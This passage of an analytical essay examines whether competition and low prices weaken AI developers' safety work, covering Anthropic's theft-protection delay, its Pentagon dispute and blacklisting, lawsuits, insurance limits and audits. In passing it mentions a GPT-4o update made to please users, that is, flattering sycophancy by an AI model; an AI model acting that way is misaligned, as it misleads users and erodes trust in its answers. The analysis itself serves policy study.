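In another delay described in the prospectus, Anthropic postponed the first stage of training a new frontier model by more than a month to better protect the model's parameters from theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month*. Anthropic warned investors that safety measures may slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue growth.

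Protection against theft is unusual among safeguards because it benefits both the public and the developer. A thief could run the stolen model without its external filters, and a competitor could undercut the developer because it had not paid for the training. The delay shows that Anthropic will give up time for security, but is weaker evidence that the company would do the same for a safeguard that benefits only the public.

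### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's most expensive known stand on safety began with a disagreement over a $200 million agreement it signed with the US Defense Department in July 2025. The department later wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted assurances that the department would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance (Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026)). Anthropic said that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights.

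The talks failed, and the dispute grew far beyond the original contract:

- In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.
- In March, the Pentagon designated the company a national security risk to its supply chain.
- In August, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of the two legal designations as unlawful retaliation and blocked the government-wide ban (Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).
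- On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Even $2 billion would be ten times the value of the 2025 contract. Anthropic made this claim while suing the government, so it had a reason to emphasize its losses, and the figure does not measure canceled contracts.

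Anthropic could plausibly lose business outside the Pentagon too because of the designation. *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, written by lawyers for Law360, suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that customers might delay purchases, decide against buying or demand extra contractual protections (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warned that its views on AI safety could bring "political backlash" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

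The dispute was over limits on how the Pentagon could use Claude, not over price. This fits Cowen's view that pressure from consumers is generally benign but military buyers are an exception. The appeals court also accepted that limits could be a reliability problem, citing the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during a military operation. An ordinary customer who dislikes a safeguard can only take its business elsewhere, but the government could also discourage other customers from buying from Anthropic, so much of the company's loss reflects political power.

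#### Did the dispute win customers?

Some consumers may have chosen Claude because they admired Anthropic's refusal. A rise in sign-ups after February would not be enough to show this, because Anthropic was already growing fast and kept releasing new models. A better test would be to compare Claude's new subscriptions with its rivals' over the same weeks and to ask new subscribers why they joined.

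The gain would also have to be large to cover the reported loss. At $20 a month, replacing each $1 billion of lost annual revenue would take about 4.2 million additional subscribers. Zou's survey gives some reason to doubt that trust would attract that many, because far more people trusted Claude than used it as their main assistant.

Anthropic could afford the dispute. Mowshowitz reports that it had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion, and took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. A company that hosts open-weight models at prices close to its costs could not turn down a large customer so easily. Price competition may therefore weaken safety by reducing the profits that let a company refuse business, even if the dispute with the customer is not about price.

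### Where low prices do affect safety

Price was not the main pressure in any of these cases. OpenAI introduced its exception and Anthropic adopted its new policy in response to rivals' capabilities and weak safeguards, the GPT-4o update came from a desire to please users, and the Pentagon dispute was political. Cheap models could still make the first two problems worse, because capable models with weak safeguards could reach the market sooner.

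More direct evidence comes from two smaller decisions that left users of cheap or free products with less of some kind of safety work. OpenAI stopped automatically giving free users the reasoning models that had done better in its safety tests, probably to save money, though it had already retrained its default model. Anthropic examined Haiku 4.5 less thoroughly than its frontier models, but Haiku 4.5 may have been too weak to cause a catastrophe.

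The best test would compare safety budgets and staff at frontier developers with those at developers that compete mainly on price, but the public evidence is much more limited. R1's safety training and the review system on DeepSeek's own service show that DeepSeek, a low-price developer, spent something on safety. They don't show how much it spent or whether competition made it spend less. GLM-5.2's resistance to known hijacking attacks suggests that Z.ai also did some security work.

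Independent safety indexes could help by comparing many developers on the same criteria. But if an index relies on published policies, readers cannot easily tell a company that does little safety work from one that publishes little about it. More useful information would include how many people work on safety, how much computing power they use, and whether they can delay a release. Researchers would also have to compare companies of similar size, since a small developer may spend less on everything.

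### What makes unsafe conduct expensive

Lawsuits, investigations, insurance and audits can give a developer a reason to pay for safety even when its customers do not. They affect a company that sells access to a model differently from one that only publishes its weights.

| Pressure | Company that sells access | Company that only publishes weights |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection cases | Strong when it misleads or harms its own users | Weaker, because it may have no direct users |
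| Insurance | Premiums and exclusions can reward safety, up to the insurer's limit | Little effect unless it needs insurance |
| White House accord | Audits for companies that signed | Audits only if it signed |
| Laws requiring published safety frameworks | Can apply to frontier developers | Can also apply, but harder to enforce abroad |

Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 on consumer protection grounds, alleging that it had presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. CBS News reported the same month that the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations.

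Such cases can bring legal fees and bad publicity even before a court rules. They give developers a reason to protect vulnerable users and to avoid exaggerated claims about safety. They do less for someone who is defrauded by a stranger using a chatbot. A company could also respond by making fewer public promises instead of making its model safer.

A developer that only publishes weights is harder to reach in this way. It might still face a claim over what it said about its model, but it has no chat service to withdraw and may have no money or staff in the United States. Many developers publish weights and also run services. DeepSeek, for example, sells access to its models and runs its own chat service. Regulators could act against that service, but this would not remove the downloaded copies of the weights.

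#### Insurance has a ceiling

Insurers can reward safety by charging careful companies less. But Anthropic warned in its prospectus that no single insurer, and possibly not the whole insurance industry, could cover the worst AI accidents.

That limit greatly weakens the incentive. Suppose an insurer will pay at most $1 billion, and an accident that does $100 billion of damage has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year. A safeguard that halves the chance prevents an expected $50 million of harm a year but reduces the insurer's expected payout by only $500,000, so even a perfectly informed insurer would have little reason to offer a larger discount. Insurance is better suited to frequent, moderate losses such as bad advice or leaked data, which are also the accidents that Tsoy's model covers.

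#### Audits and disclosure

The White House accord could make safety work easier for outsiders to check. Its six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The accord covers some developers of open-weight models, including Meta and Nvidia, but not DeepSeek, Z.ai, Tencent or MiniMax, whose Flash models handled much of OpenRouter's traffic in November.

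An audit could help a careful developer prove it is safer than its rivals, which is what honest sellers in Akerlof's market need. But an audit changes a buyer's choice only if the buyer cares about what the auditor measured. It was also not yet clear whether auditors would examine cheap models as closely as frontier ones.

Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require some frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic says voluntary policies like its own helped shape these laws. The laws make it harder for a developer to change its policy unnoticed, but a company can comply with a disclosure rule and still spend little on safety.

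When an open-weight model causes harm, the easiest company to hold responsible is often the business using it. If a court made Airbnb pay for harm caused by its customized version of Qwen, Airbnb would have good reason to test the model and add filters. The ruling might put little pressure on Alibaba, which receives no fee from Airbnb, and it would put none on someone who downloaded Qwen to commit fraud.
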